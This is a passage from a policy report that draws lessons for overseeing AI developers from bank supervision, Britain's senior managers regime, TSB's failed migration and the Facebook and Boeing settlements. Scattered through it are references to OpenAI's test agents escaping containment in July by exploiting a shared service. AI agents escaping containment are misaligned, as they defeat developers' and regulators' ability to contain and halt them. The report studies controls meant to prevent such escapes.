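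Newell reads the same 31 findings differently and argues that the examiners were assertive enough but focused on the wrong things. Thirteen of the findings were about computer systems and security, while only six concerned the bank's access to cash and only one concerned interest rates. In his view, a long list with no order of priority distracted managers from the risks that destroyed the bank. Even the findings on cash and interest rates mostly criticised how the bank measured those risks, not how large they were.

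The interest-rate findings support his argument. Examiners noted weaknesses at each annual examination from 2020 to 2022 but issued no finding until November 2022. But the governance findings are harder to dismiss as paperwork, because they concerned the directors and risk staff who should have noticed the danger in the bonds.

US regulators have since accepted much of the critics' case. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, said the new approach was meant to sharpen its focus, not narrow it (Federal Reserve, 2025). Under the version that Guynn and Williams issued in April 2026, examiners may issue a finding about a bank's soundness only if a deficiency creates "a significant probability of significant harm" to the bank's finances, or has already caused such harm. An enforcement action over an unsafe practice requires both the probability and the harm to be "abnormal",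 meaning substantially higher than significant.

The Federal Reserve also began reviewing its open findings in February 2026, and has closed some or downgraded them to non-binding observations. According to American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*, it changed its ratings too, and more large banks now count as well managed, which allows them to expand.

Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026) reports that the two agencies adopted a similar rule in August, which took effect on 2 November. Under the rule, they may issue a finding over an imprudent practice only if it has caused material financial harm or could reasonably be expected to. To call the practice unsafe, which allows stronger measures, they must show that such harm is "likely" or has already happened. In *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring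 Attention* (2026), the agencies cite Silicon Valley Bank's failure as a reason to concentrate on financial risks.

Barr (2025), in *The Case for Strong, Effective Banking Supervision*, replies that weak management appears early, in unclear responsibilities and in warnings that do not reach senior managers, and "rarely shows up first as a capital or liquidity problem". Examiners who wait for financial evidence will therefore act too late. He cites research by OCC economists that found that a bank's management rating helps to predict its later performance. He also objects to the Federal Reserve's plan to cut its supervision staff in Washington by 30% by the end of 2026.

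Both sides have a point about Silicon Valley Bank. The Federal Reserve's inspector general took a position between them in *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), which recommends that examiners consider both forward-looking risks and financial indicators.

Barr's argument is stronger for AI developers, whose dangers do not show up on a balance sheet. The findings that Newell considers a distraction at a bank would be central at a developer. The 13 findings on computer systems included some about who had administrator access, whether the bank logged its use, and whether staff fixed known security flaws. OpenAI's agents escaped in July through these kinds of weakness.

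The new thresholds would be a poor fit for rare disasters, as some commenters told the OCC and FDIC. Suppose that weak controls give each of five developers a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. An examiner could hardly call a catastrophe at any one of them likely. Over ten years, though, if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.98^50 = 64%.

The OCC and FDIC declined to attach a percentage or a time limit to "likely", but require something more than a mere possibility.

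A duty written into law avoids much of this difficulty. Under the new OCC and FDIC rule, examiners may still issue a finding for an actual violation of banking law, whether or not financial harm is likely. TD's inadequate programme was itself a violation, so examiners could presumably still have ordered the bank to fix it. If a statute required AI developers to isolate their test machines, an examiner who found one connected to the internet would not have to estimate the chance of a disaster before issuing a finding.

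The two approaches also differ on how to confirm a repair. Guynn and Williams tell examiners to rely on a bank's internal auditors where those auditors are effective, and not to test whether a repair lasts. If the repair fails, examiners can issue a new finding. Skipping the test is reasonable when a failed repair means more paperwork or a modest loss. At OpenAI, where the early July repair left the basic weakness in place, a second review like the one in the Wells Fargo order would have been worth the delay.

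### A growth cap for an AI developer

A regulator could hold back a developer's training, internal use of models or releases until an outsider had confirmed that the controls worked. Each restriction would have had a different effect on OpenAI's tests in July.

| What the cap limits | How officials could measure it | Effect on the July tests | How a developer could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
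| Training | Computing operations in the largest run, or in all training over a quarter | Little, because the prototype already existed | Use better methods to get more from the same computing power |
| Internal use | Number of agents running and what they can access | Could have stopped or shrunk the tests | Leave runs off the list, or use fewer but more capable agents |
| Release | Whether customers can use the model | None, because OpenAI never meant to release the prototype | Keep using the model internally |

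A limit on releases would be the easiest to check and would put heavy commercial pressure on the company. But it would do nothing about accidents in testing, and might encourage the developer to rely more on unreleased models. A limit on internal use would address the danger most directly, but officials would have to count agents from the developer's own logs, so they would first need to confirm that the logs were complete.

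Computing power seems to be an AI developer's closest equivalent to a bank's assets. California and the European Union already use it to decide which developers their laws cover, so companies have to estimate it. But nobody has rules for what counts as training that are comparable to accountants' long-established rules for what counts as an asset. Reinforcement learning, for example, can use the same machines as testing a model or serving customers.

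A fixed cap on computing power would also weaken over time. Suppose a regulator limits a developer to 5 × 10^26 operations per training run, and better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability each year. After a year, the developer could train a model that would previously have needed 10^27 operations. To hold ability steady, the regulator would have to halve the limit every year, a steeper reduction than the 7% that TD's regulator can order.

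A cap of a few months could also put more pressure on an AI developer than seven years did on Wells Fargo. The bank expected its cap to cost less than 2% of its annual profit at first, and it could rearrange its business to keep the most valuable parts growing. A developer that could not train a larger model for a year might fall behind its competitors for good. That risk would give it a strong reason to fight the order in court or to declare the repair finished too soon. The developer would also need to run some tests to show that its repairs work, so the order would have to allow these under supervision.

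No US agency has clear authority to impose a growth cap on an AI developer. The Federal Reserve capped Wells Fargo's growth under the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, which lets it order a bank to stop unsafe practices and correct their causes. Wells Fargo consented to the order and gave up its right to challenge it in court. Banks are more likely to consent because they need their regulators' permission to expand, whereas an AI developer needs no comparable permission to train a model.

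Existing powers fill only part of the gap. The European Commission can limit releases by restricting a model's availability. California's SB 53 provides for penalties, but the state would have to persuade a judge to limit testing or training through an injunction. New legislation could grant the authority to impose such limits, perhaps through one of the proposals to put government evaluators inside AI companies.

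The regulator would also need people who could judge whether the problems had been fixed. At Wells Fargo, an outside expert reviewed the changes and the Federal Reserve then made its own decision. For an AI developer, examiners would have to repeat connection tests, stage false alerts, read the logs and ask staff what they did. Deciding whether a developer could safely resume training would take a larger team than the one that investigated OpenAI's agents, with access for months instead of days. The agency would need to hire that team before an accident happened.

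Silicon Valley Bank's examiners hesitated to act despite having legal powers and months of access. One remedy is to make restrictions automatic, as they are for banks that run short of capital. For example, a developer that missed the deadline for fixing an urgent weakness would be barred from starting a larger training run unless a senior official signed a written exception. A pause would then be the default, as it is under OpenAI's rule on severe alerts.

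An automatic rule could discourage examiners from issuing findings, because each one might halt a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It would work best for a short list of controls with clear pass-or-fail criteria, such as whether a test machine can reach the internet or whether a shutdown order stops every running copy of a model.

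## The United Kingdom's senior managers regime: named people answer for controls

A growth cap or a fine falls on the bank, and the executive whose department failed may lose nothing. Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in March 2016, requires every bank to put a named person in charge of each important part of its business, and regulators can fine or ban anyone who fails to take reasonable steps to run that part properly. The regime covers the kind of financial controls that US executives certify under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but also matters such as computer systems, suppliers and whistleblowing.

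The regime was a response to the 2008 financial crisis, in which rescuing British banks cost taxpayers £133 billion in cash at the peak. In *Changing banking for good* (2013), the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found that an "accountability firewall" had protected senior bankers. Committees made the decisions, and executives mostly pleaded ignorance when something went wrong. Regulators already had to approve senior bankers, but the banks had not given those bankers clear responsibilities, so it was rarely possible to show who was at fault. The commission concluded that there could be no accountability unless responsibility rested with individuals.

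### The parts of the regime

Two regulators run the regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how financial companies treat their customers and behave in markets.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Financial Conduct Authority or both must approve a senior manager before that person starts work. The PRA received 1,360 applications in the year to September 2020, approved 1,146 and interviewed around 5% of candidates, according to its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). It had never formally rejected anyone, because companies can withdraw an application that is going badly, as they did with 98 applications.

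Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. The bank also draws up a responsibilities map showing who manages what and who reports to whom. The regulators list duties that a bank must always assign to somebody, including its handling of whistleblowers and its use of outside suppliers. Before anything goes wrong, an official can therefore check the map for risks that nobody is responsible for.

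Some staff below the senior managers, such as traders, could still do serious harm. The bank itself must certify every year that they are fit for their jobs. When it hires a senior manager or one of these staff, it must obtain references covering the previous six years, so that people with bad records cannot move quietly from one bank to another.

The central duty is to take reasonable steps. Under the FCA's *Individual Accountability (Enforcement) (Duty of Responsibility) Instrument 2017* (2017), the regulator has to prove that:

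- the company broke a rule
- the manager was responsible for the activity in which this happened
- the manager did not take the steps that a competent person in the same position would have taken at the time to prevent it.

The parliamentary commission wanted managers to have to prove their innocence once regulators had taken successful action against the company, but the regulator bears the burden of proof.

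Besides the map, the FCA examines emails, minutes and phone recordings to see what the manager actually did. It considers whether the manager delegated to someone capable and then checked their work, challenged the information they received, and sought independent expert advice where necessary. It also considers whether they let the business expand without assessing the risks. A separate conduct rule requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to make sure their part of the business follows the regulators' rules. The PRA used that rule after a computer failure at TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers.

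### TSB's failed migration

TSB had separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but still ran on Lloyds' computers. Its new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell, wanted to move TSB to a version of its own system, which Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, would build and operate. Nearly everything would move in one weekend, and afterwards TSB would be largely unable to return to Lloyds' system.

The new system had two data centres that were supposed to run together, so that the bank could keep running if one failed. TSB planned to test both under heavy use, but in the weeks before the move SABIS proposed testing only one, and TSB's technology staff agreed. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2022) to the bank, the staff made this decision informally and did not document or escalate it, because they did not see it as a risk. After the move, errors in how the two centres worked together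 locked customers out of the bank's website and app.

TSB also relied too heavily on what its supplier, SABIS, told it. SABIS used 85 other companies, and TSB had no direct contracts with them for this work. On 5 April 2018, SABIS wrote to TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, saying it felt "comfortable" that the remaining tests would reveal no cause for concern. It added that three of its four most critical suppliers had confirmed they were ready and that it expected the fourth to do the same. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) to Abarca describes these assurances as partly statements of good intention, and most of them came with caveats about unfinished work.

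Abarca did not ask for an updated letter. He told the board, in a single paragraph, that SABIS was prepared and that its confirmation could be relied on. The board's papers included a 972-page memorandum recommending the move, but not the letter. The heads of TSB's other departments had all signed identical statements that they were ready.

TSB had reasons to doubt SABIS. There had been repeated problems with services that had already moved, including the mobile app and cash machines, and an October 2017 report had warned the board that TSB could not fully assess the risks from SABIS and its suppliers. The bank used the three lines model and had more than 40 reports from outside consultants. But some reviews by its risk staff and internal auditors were limited in scope, and nobody seems to have discussed those limits with the board at crucial moments.

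TSB moved its systems over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The failures that followed affected all its branches and 1.9 million customers, and service did not return to normal until December. TSB paid customers £32.7 million in redress. According to the Bank of England, the FCA and the PRA fined TSB £48.65 million in December 2022, after a 30% discount for settling.

The PRA fined Abarca £81,620 in April 2023, five years after the failure. It started with his income for the year before the move, took 15% for the seriousness of the breach, and applied the same discount for settling:

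£777,357 × 0.15 × 0.70 ≈ £81,620.

The PRA penalised him for failing to supervise SABIS properly and for relying on its letter without investigating further. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless.

Anthropic made a similar mistake with its contractor Irregular. The PRA says senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities". By that standard, an executive in charge of Anthropic's tests would have had to get evidence that the machines were offline, whatever the contract said.

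The regime did not prevent TSB's failure. TSB's responsibilities map named Abarca as the owner of the risk that the migration would disrupt the bank, which made it easier to decide whom to investigate afterwards. But the PRA did not include the untested data centre among Abarca's failings, so no individual was penalised for one of the worst decisions in the migration.

### The regime's record

The best-known case is that of Jes Staley, who as chief executive of Barclays tried to identify the author of an anonymous letter about an executive the bank had hired. In 2018 the two regulators fined him £642,430. The case is relevant to AI developers because anonymous reporting is a control too, and a powerful executive can disable it simply by making staff afraid to use it. (In 2025 a tribunal upheld a penalty against Staley in a separate case about his candour with the FCA, according to Stephenson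 Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor*.)

Such cases are rare. Financial Reporter's *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR* reports, based on a freedom of information request, that the FCA had opened 64 investigations under the regime and taken enforcement action in one. GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR* identifies that case as Staley's. The count excludes the PRA's fine on Abarca, and more than half of the investigations were still open. Later figures from the law firm HSF Kramer (2024) show that the FCA had taken action in only two senior manager cases since 2022, while it closed 32.

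Few penalties could mean that managers have become more careful or that the regulators struggle to prove cases. Survey evidence supports the first explanation. In the PRA's 2020 review, 94% of senior managers and 96% of companies that answered said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. However, companies may be reluctant to criticise a regime to the regulator that runs it, and the PRA itself urged caution. Reid's *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* adds that the sample covered less than 10% of the companies the PRA regulates.

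In a more independent survey by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, the share of bank employees who agreed that their leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. That is modest support for the regime, since other changes in those years could also explain the rise. The PRA found no clear evidence that the regime had led banks to cut executives' pay more often after failures. In about four and a half years, companies had notified it of only 16 cases of disciplining a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules, although there were about 7,850 senior manager posts.

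### The reforms since 2025

In July 2025 the Treasury began consulting on changes to the law, and in April 2026 it confirmed that it and the regulators aimed to halve the regime's administrative burden. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out plans to remove the certification rules and the detailed requirements for statements of responsibilities from statute, so that the regulators can write lighter versions. For some posts, a company would only have to notify the regulators of an appointment instead of waiting for approval, though the people in those posts would still have the same duties.

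The bill that would make these changes entered Parliament in May 2026 and had not become law by early November (Salem and Borley, 2026, *The parliamentary bill that could speed up the FCA*). On 22 October the regulators opened consultations on the rules that would follow. The FCA estimates that the proposals could save companies £229.9 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warn that replacing approval with notification could let unsuitable people become senior managers.

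The proposed cuts mostly affect checks on who gets a job and would keep the duty to take reasonable steps. This suggests that a legislature borrowing from the regime should start with that duty and a short map of who is responsible for what, and leave out mass certification of staff.

### A responsibility map for one test

An AI developer could draw up a map for each type of test it runs. The map for a hacking test like the one OpenAI was running in July might look like this.

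| Responsibility | Named owner | What the owner should be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Head of research infrastructure | A connection test on every machine before the run, and a list of services the agents share |
| Contractors | Head of evaluations | The developer's own inspection of the contractor's machines |
| Monitoring and halting | Head of security | Records that monitoring covered the whole run, that any engineer on duty could stop it alone, and what they did about each alert |
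| Restarting | Chief safety officer | A written explanation of the cause, signed before the run resumes |
| Telling others | General counsel | Notice to the other owners within an hour of a breach, to the chief executive and board within a day, and to affected outsiders and regulators by a set deadline |

The engineers on duty can halt a run but are not on the list of owners. Under this map, OpenAI's head of security would have had to explain why the on-call staff in June apparently had no rule that favoured stopping a run. One person owns the test and another owns the restart, because the people who want the results have a reason to resume quickly.

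Much of the benefit would come before the test begins, when people argue over who is responsible for what. Either infrastructure or security could be responsible for the shared service that OpenAI's agents exploited, and each department might assume that the other was watching it.

Proving that a manager took reasonable steps could be harder at an AI developer than at a bank. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) summarises the Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance published in July. The review found that the regime comes under strain when an AI system acts on its own within set limits and a person only monitors it, because it is hard to show that the person had meaningful control. Most tests of agents at an AI developer would have this problem. A manager could still show that staff had checked the machines, watched the alerts and practised stopping a run.

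### Arguments over personal liability

Personal liability is meant to stop executives from treating fines as a business cost that shareholders pay. One speaker quoted by GRIP says a board "nods off" when it hears about fines on companies but listens when its own members could be fined or disqualified.

The fines themselves are probably too small and too rare to have that effect. If 1 in 64 investigations leads to a fine like Abarca's, an executive who is certain to face an investigation has an expected fine of

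£81,620 ÷ 64 ≈ £1,275.

Even if the true chance is ten times higher, the expected fine is less than 2% of what Abarca earned in a year. Any deterrent must come mainly from the investigation, the publicity and the threat to a career in finance. The career threat depends on the regulators' power to keep people out of the industry, but nobody needs a regulator's approval to run a laboratory at an AI developer.

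Critics worry that companies will find a scapegoat, and Abarca's case partly supports them. The PRA acknowledged that he had been instrumental in postponing the migration once, and it found that his failings contributed to only some of the bank's breaches. In its notice to TSB, it also criticised planning that started from a target date and worked backwards, for which he was not solely responsible. But Abarca had run SABIS's Spanish business before joining TSB, so he was well placed to ask SABIS harder questions.

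The head of safety would be the obvious scapegoat at an AI developer, since that person may have a senior title but no power to delay a launch. The reasonable-steps test offers some protection because it judges people by their actual role. A safety chief who asked in writing for a delay and was overruled would have a good defence. A better protection is to make the executives who control the research budget and the launch date answer for the risks they create.

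Defensive paperwork is a more serious problem. A manager who may have to prove what they did has a reason to record everything, and TSB's identical statements and 972-page memorandum show how little a board can learn from such records. Companies told the Treasury that the annual certificates had become a formality. Still, paperwork did not protect Abarca, whose signed paragraph became evidence against him. Regulators can reduce the problem by asking for a few records that are hard to produce without doing the work, such as the output of a connection test.

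Personal liability may also put good candidates off. Several companies told the Treasury that it deters recruits from abroad, particularly Americans, and in 2020 the PRA reported concerns that cautious companies would choose managers who resembled the existing ones. These companies had an interest in lighter rules, and this evidence does not show how many people turned jobs down. But the risk seems greater in AI safety, where few people are qualified and nobody yet knows which precautions are sufficient. A legislature could limit the liability of safety staff to decisions they have the power to make, such as whether a test may restart. Some candidates might prefer a post with that power to one that only lets them advise.

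## Facebook and Boeing: compliance programmes imposed by settlement

Senior managers at British banks know in advance which controls they answer for, but a company in the United States often gets its most detailed compliance instructions later, in a settlement that ends a government case against it. Facebook accepted such a settlement in 2012 and Boeing in 2021, and the government later accused both of violating the terms. An outside assessor had approved Facebook's privacy controls while an app was taking data about millions of users. Boeing had promised to prevent fraud, but its next accident resulted from a manufacturing error in which workers left out four bolts.

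### How prosecutors judge a programme

The US Sentencing Guidelines, which judges use to calculate criminal fines, have given companies credit for good compliance programmes since 1991. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Effective Compliance and Ethics Program* (2013), a company must exercise "due diligence to prevent and detect criminal conduct" and promote a culture of obeying the law. It needs written standards, a board that oversees the programme, a senior person in charge, and day-to-day managers with enough resources and direct access to the board. It must also train staff, audit the programme, offer a confidential way to report problems, discipline offenders, and fix whatever allowed an offence to happen. A single offence does not prove a programme is ineffective, according to *18 U.S.C. app. § 8B2.1* (VictimLaw, 2018).

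The judge gives a convicted company a culpability score, which starts at five points and determines the multiplier for a base fine. An effective programme takes off three points. If the base fine is $50 million and nothing else changes the score, five points give a range of $50 million to $100 million. Two points give

0.4 × $50 million to 0.8 × $50 million, or $20 million to $40 million.

Courts almost never grant this reduction. In its thirty-year review of the guidelines, the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2022) found that only 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced since 1992 had received it. That figure partly reflects a selection effect, because prosecutors may not charge a company whose programme impresses them.

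A good programme therefore helps a company more before a case reaches a judge. The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) tells prosecutors to ask whether a programme is well designed, whether it has the resources and power to function, and whether it works in practice. The questions about design and practice match an auditor's tests of design and operating effectiveness. Those tests can miss a lack of power, because a safety team could faithfully follow a sensible procedure and still be unable to stop a launch.

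The guidance is most useful where it suggests specific evidence. Prosecutors may ask whether a company tests its hotline by following a report from start to finish, whether staff with approval authority know when to escalate a concern, and whether the company learns from failures elsewhere in its industry. Anthropic could cite the search it began after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face intrusion as evidence of the last.

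### What a company gains, and the policy today

In March 2026 the Justice Department adopted a single policy for all corporate crime except antitrust. Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) explains that prosecutors will decline to charge a company that promptly reports its own misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the causes, unless there are aggravating circumstances. A company that narrowly misses those conditions gets a non-prosecution agreement and pays 50% to 75% less than the bottom of the guideline range. Other companies can get a reduction of at most 50%.

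These discounts affect whether a company has reason to look for its own errors. In the earlier example of an error with a one in ten chance of coming to light, a company gained from looking only if self-reporting cut the fine by more than 90%. A 75% discount is too small to meet that test, but a decision not to prosecute does meet it, even though the company must still give up its profits from the misconduct and compensate victims.

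The department has also become more reluctant to appoint independent monitors. Galeotti's *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (2025) told prosecutors to weigh a monitor's benefits against its cost, cap its hourly rates and approve its budget. Compliance Week's *Assessing the impact of the DOJ’s monitorship policy six months in* (2025) reports that some existing monitorships ended early. Under the March policy, companies that report themselves and cooperate fully will not get a monitor, according to Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026).

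One of Galeotti's criteria could support appointing a monitor for an AI developer. He considers a monitor unnecessary where a company's main regulator can make sure the company builds an effective programme. Banks have such a regulator, but no US agency routinely examines how AI developers contain their models.

On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on judging compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use "Super Intelligence", its new name for AI. According to *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026), prosecutors should ask whether a company's records allow a reliable account of people's instructions, decisions and warnings, and of what the system did. OpenAI would have difficulty giving part of that account, because rebuilding its shared service in July wiped the agents' message board.

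The memo creates no new legal duties and requires no particular method of keeping records. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the department does not intend to act as a "general regulator" of AI. Prosecutors will look at a developer's programme only if they suspect a crime, and US computer-crime law mostly requires someone to have acted knowingly or intentionally. If AI agents break into another company's servers without an employee telling them to, there may be no crime to investigate.

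### Facebook: an assessor that found nothing wrong

In its first case against Facebook, the FTC said the company had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly allowed others to see it. Under the order that took effect in 2012, Facebook paid no fine but had to stop misrepresenting its privacy practices, run a comprehensive privacy programme and hire an outside assessor to review it every two years until 2032.

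Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC. In 2014 the researcher Aleksandr Kogan used a personality quiz app to collect data about Facebook users and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. About 270,000 people installed the app, but Facebook's platform also let it collect data about their friends. Facebook later estimated that this had exposed the data of as many as 87 million people.

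PwC approved Facebook's controls in its report on the two years to February 2015, which covered most of the period when the app was collecting data. Facebook learned from a newspaper article in December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica had the data. In its next report, on the two years to February 2017, PwC again found that the privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness".

An assessor could have carried out every planned test competently and still reached that conclusion. Facebook had built its platform to supply the friends' data, so the app did not have to defeat any control to get it. The weakness was in the design, and the assessor was checking a programme whose contents Facebook had largely chosen. The privacy lawyer Megan Gray also criticised the FTC, in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018), for accepting assessments that relied heavily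 on what a company's managers said about their own controls.

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the 2012 order, according to the FTC's fact sheet. This was about 9% of its 2018 revenue. *Facebook $5 Billion U.S. Privacy Settlement Approved by FTC* (McLaughlin and Stoller, 2019) reported that the commissioners had approved the settlement by three votes to two. Rohit Chopra, who voted against it, objected that it protected Facebook's executives and left the company's incentive to collect data intact. The Congressional Research Service's *Facebook’s $5 Billion Privacy Settlement with the Federal Trade Commission* (2019) confirms that the FTC gave up any claim that Facebook's officers had violated the 2012 order.

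The new order tried to fix several faults in the old one:

- A committee of independent directors oversees privacy. The FTC (2019) explains that removing a member takes two-thirds of the voting shares, more than Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls.
- Zuckerberg and the company's compliance officers must each certify every quarter that the company is following its privacy programme. A false certification exposes the person who signed it to civil and criminal penalties.
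- The assessor must gather and test evidence independently, and may not rely primarily on what managers say. The assessor also meets the board committee without management present.
- The FTC must approve the assessor and can have it removed.

There is some evidence that the stronger assessor did better. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had broken its commitments again. It accused Meta of misleading parents about whom their children could talk to on the Messenger Kids app, and of letting some app developers keep access to users' data after it had promised to end it. This time the FTC could also cite the assessor, who had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme.

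The FTC proposed to stop Meta from making money from the data of users under 18. It also proposed to bar new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme fully complied with the order. This restriction is similar to the growth caps that bank regulators use. Meta called the proposal "a political stunt" and said the agency had given it no chance to discuss the allegations.

Meta then went to court, arguing that the FTC could not rewrite a settlement without its consent. In November 2023 a federal judge held that his court had no power to decide the matter at that stage, and in March 2024 another judge refused to halt the FTC's proceeding while Meta challenged the agency's structure as unconstitutional. The assessor had apparently done what PwC had not, but more than three years after the FTC acted on its findings, the agency does not appear to have imposed the proposed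 changes, including the product restriction.

### Boeing: a fraud programme and a missing set of bolts

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software pushed the nose down after a sensor gave a false reading. Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, because two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation safety regulator, about the software.

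In January 2021 the department and Boeing signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but drop it later if the company keeps its promises. The charge covered what the pilots had told the FAA but not the engineering decision to let a single sensor trigger the software, so Boeing promised to improve its programme for preventing fraud. It also paid a fine of $243.6 million and much larger sums in compensation. The department decided against a monitor, partly because it believed that the misconduct had not been widespread and had not involved senior managers, so Boeing reported on its own progress.

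On 5 January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, without killing anyone. The three-year agreement had two days left to run, according to Claims Journal. Accident investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair rivets, and had closed it without replacing the four bolts that held it in place. Under Boeing's procedure, a record of the removal would have triggered an inspection, but nobody had made the required record.

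In May 2024 prosecutors concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to "design, implement, and enforce" a programme to prevent and detect violations of the fraud laws throughout its operations (Department of Justice, *United States v. The Boeing Company*). Boeing replied that it believed it had honoured the terms.

The prosecutors' finding against Boeing concerned its fraud controls, not the door plug. Even a perfect version of the programme Boeing had promised might not have prevented the bolts from being left out. Fraud law applies to factory work when someone lies about it, for example by signing for an inspection that never took place. Here, workers had failed to create a record, and investigators blamed inadequate training, guidance and supervision. A lawyer checking for false statements on the day the aircraft left the factory could have found nothing wrong.

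The FAA had the expertise to find this sort of problem but had not been looking closely enough. Mike Whitaker, the agency's head, told Congress in 2024 that its approach had been "too hands-off" and "too focused on paperwork audits". After the accident the FAA limited how many 737 MAX aircraft Boeing could build each month and sent inspectors into the factory. Six weeks of inspections revealed more about the factory than three years of reports on Boeing's anti-fraud programme. The New York Times reported that Boeing failed 33 of the 89 checks on its production of the aircraft.

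The Justice Department tried to connect its remedy to safety. Under a July 2024 plea agreement, Boeing would have pleaded guilty and accepted a monitor over its safety and quality procedures for three years. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the agreement that December, objecting that the court would have had almost no role in choosing or supervising the monitor and that the department planned to consider diversity in choosing one.

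The next agreement was weaker. In May 2025 the department signed a non-prosecution agreement, a contract under which it drops the charge without a guilty plea. American Machinist's *Boeing Avoids Prosecution, Will Pay Over $1B* (2025) puts the fine at $487.2 million but notes that Boeing got credit for the $243.6 million it had already paid, so the new money came to

$487.2 million − $243.6 million = $243.6 million.

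Boeing also agreed to put $444.5 million into a fund for the victims' families and to spend about $450 million to improve compliance, safety and quality. Boeing had to hire an "independent compliance consultant" in place of the monitor, Richer reports for the Associated Press. The consultant reports directly to the government, but its work concerns Boeing's anti-fraud programme, according to Claims Journal. The agreement lasts two years from the date Boeing hires the consultant, according to a Boeing securities filing.

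Boeing can also choose its own consultant. Fortune (2025) reports that O'Connor wrote in November 2025 that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability", but he dismissed the charge because he could not block the deal merely because he disagreed with it. Relatives of the victims appealed and lost, and the appeals court's ruling became final in June 2026.

The department thus twice applied a remedy for dishonesty to Boeing, where the greatest danger was bad engineering and manufacturing. The money set aside for safety and quality may do some good. But the person who reports to prosecutors is there to look for fraud, and FAA officials still have the strongest reason to inspect the factory.

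### Cosmetic compliance

Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor, had predicted much of this in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). She argued that US law rewards companies for having compliance programmes despite little evidence that they reduce misconduct. Judges and prosecutors cannot easily tell whether a programme works, so they look for visible features such as a code of conduct, a training course and a hotline. A company can adopt all of these cheaply without changing how it does business.

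Krawiec also explained why the problem persists. Laws on compliance are usually vague, and the lawyers and consultants who advise companies fill in the details. They earn more when programmes are elaborate, and their clients want protection from liability at low cost. In her view, society loses twice, because companies spend money on programmes that do not work and courts then go easier on companies that have them.

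Later research on employment discrimination supports her claim about judges. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) examined 1,024 federal civil-rights opinions from 1965 to 1999. It found that judges increasingly treated the existence of a grievance procedure or anti-discrimination policy as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether it worked. A regulator who gives an AI developer credit for publishing a safety framework could make the same mistake.

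Other research suggests that some parts of a programme work better than others. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly studied 708 US workplaces over three decades in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006). Diversity training and performance reviews for managers did little to bring more women and Black employees into management, while making particular people responsible for progress worked much better. This is evidence against Krawiec's most pessimistic conclusion and supports the idea behind Britain's responsibilities maps. But the companies chose their own measures, and those that made someone responsible may already have been more serious about change.

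Outside scrutiny also seems to help. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel studied US industrial plants that had promised to police their own compliance with clean-air law. Plants were more likely to keep the promise if regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment. The second finding is a reason to doubt programmes imposed by settlement, since companies nearly always sign settlements under such a threat.

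Krawiec seems right that outsiders cannot judge a programme by its features, but too pessimistic if her argument implies that no programme can work. Regulators have two main ways to tell a real programme from a cosmetic one.

One option is to look at test results. Under Galeotti's memo, prosecutors already consider whether a company has tested its new controls and whether they have been in place long enough to show that they work. A regulator could test an AI developer's controls by trying to send data out of a supposedly sealed test machine. A cosmetic programme would have trouble passing, however good its training records looked. However, companies can prepare for a familiar test, so the regulator would have to vary it.

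The other is to take the choice of assessor away from the company. Suppose an assessor earns $5 million for each review, and a critical report lowers its chance of getting the next contract from 90% to 50%. Honesty then costs the assessor

(0.9 − 0.5) × $5 million = $2 million

in expected fees, even if nobody ever asks it to soften a word.

The best evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes the experiment. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers and the state regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy.

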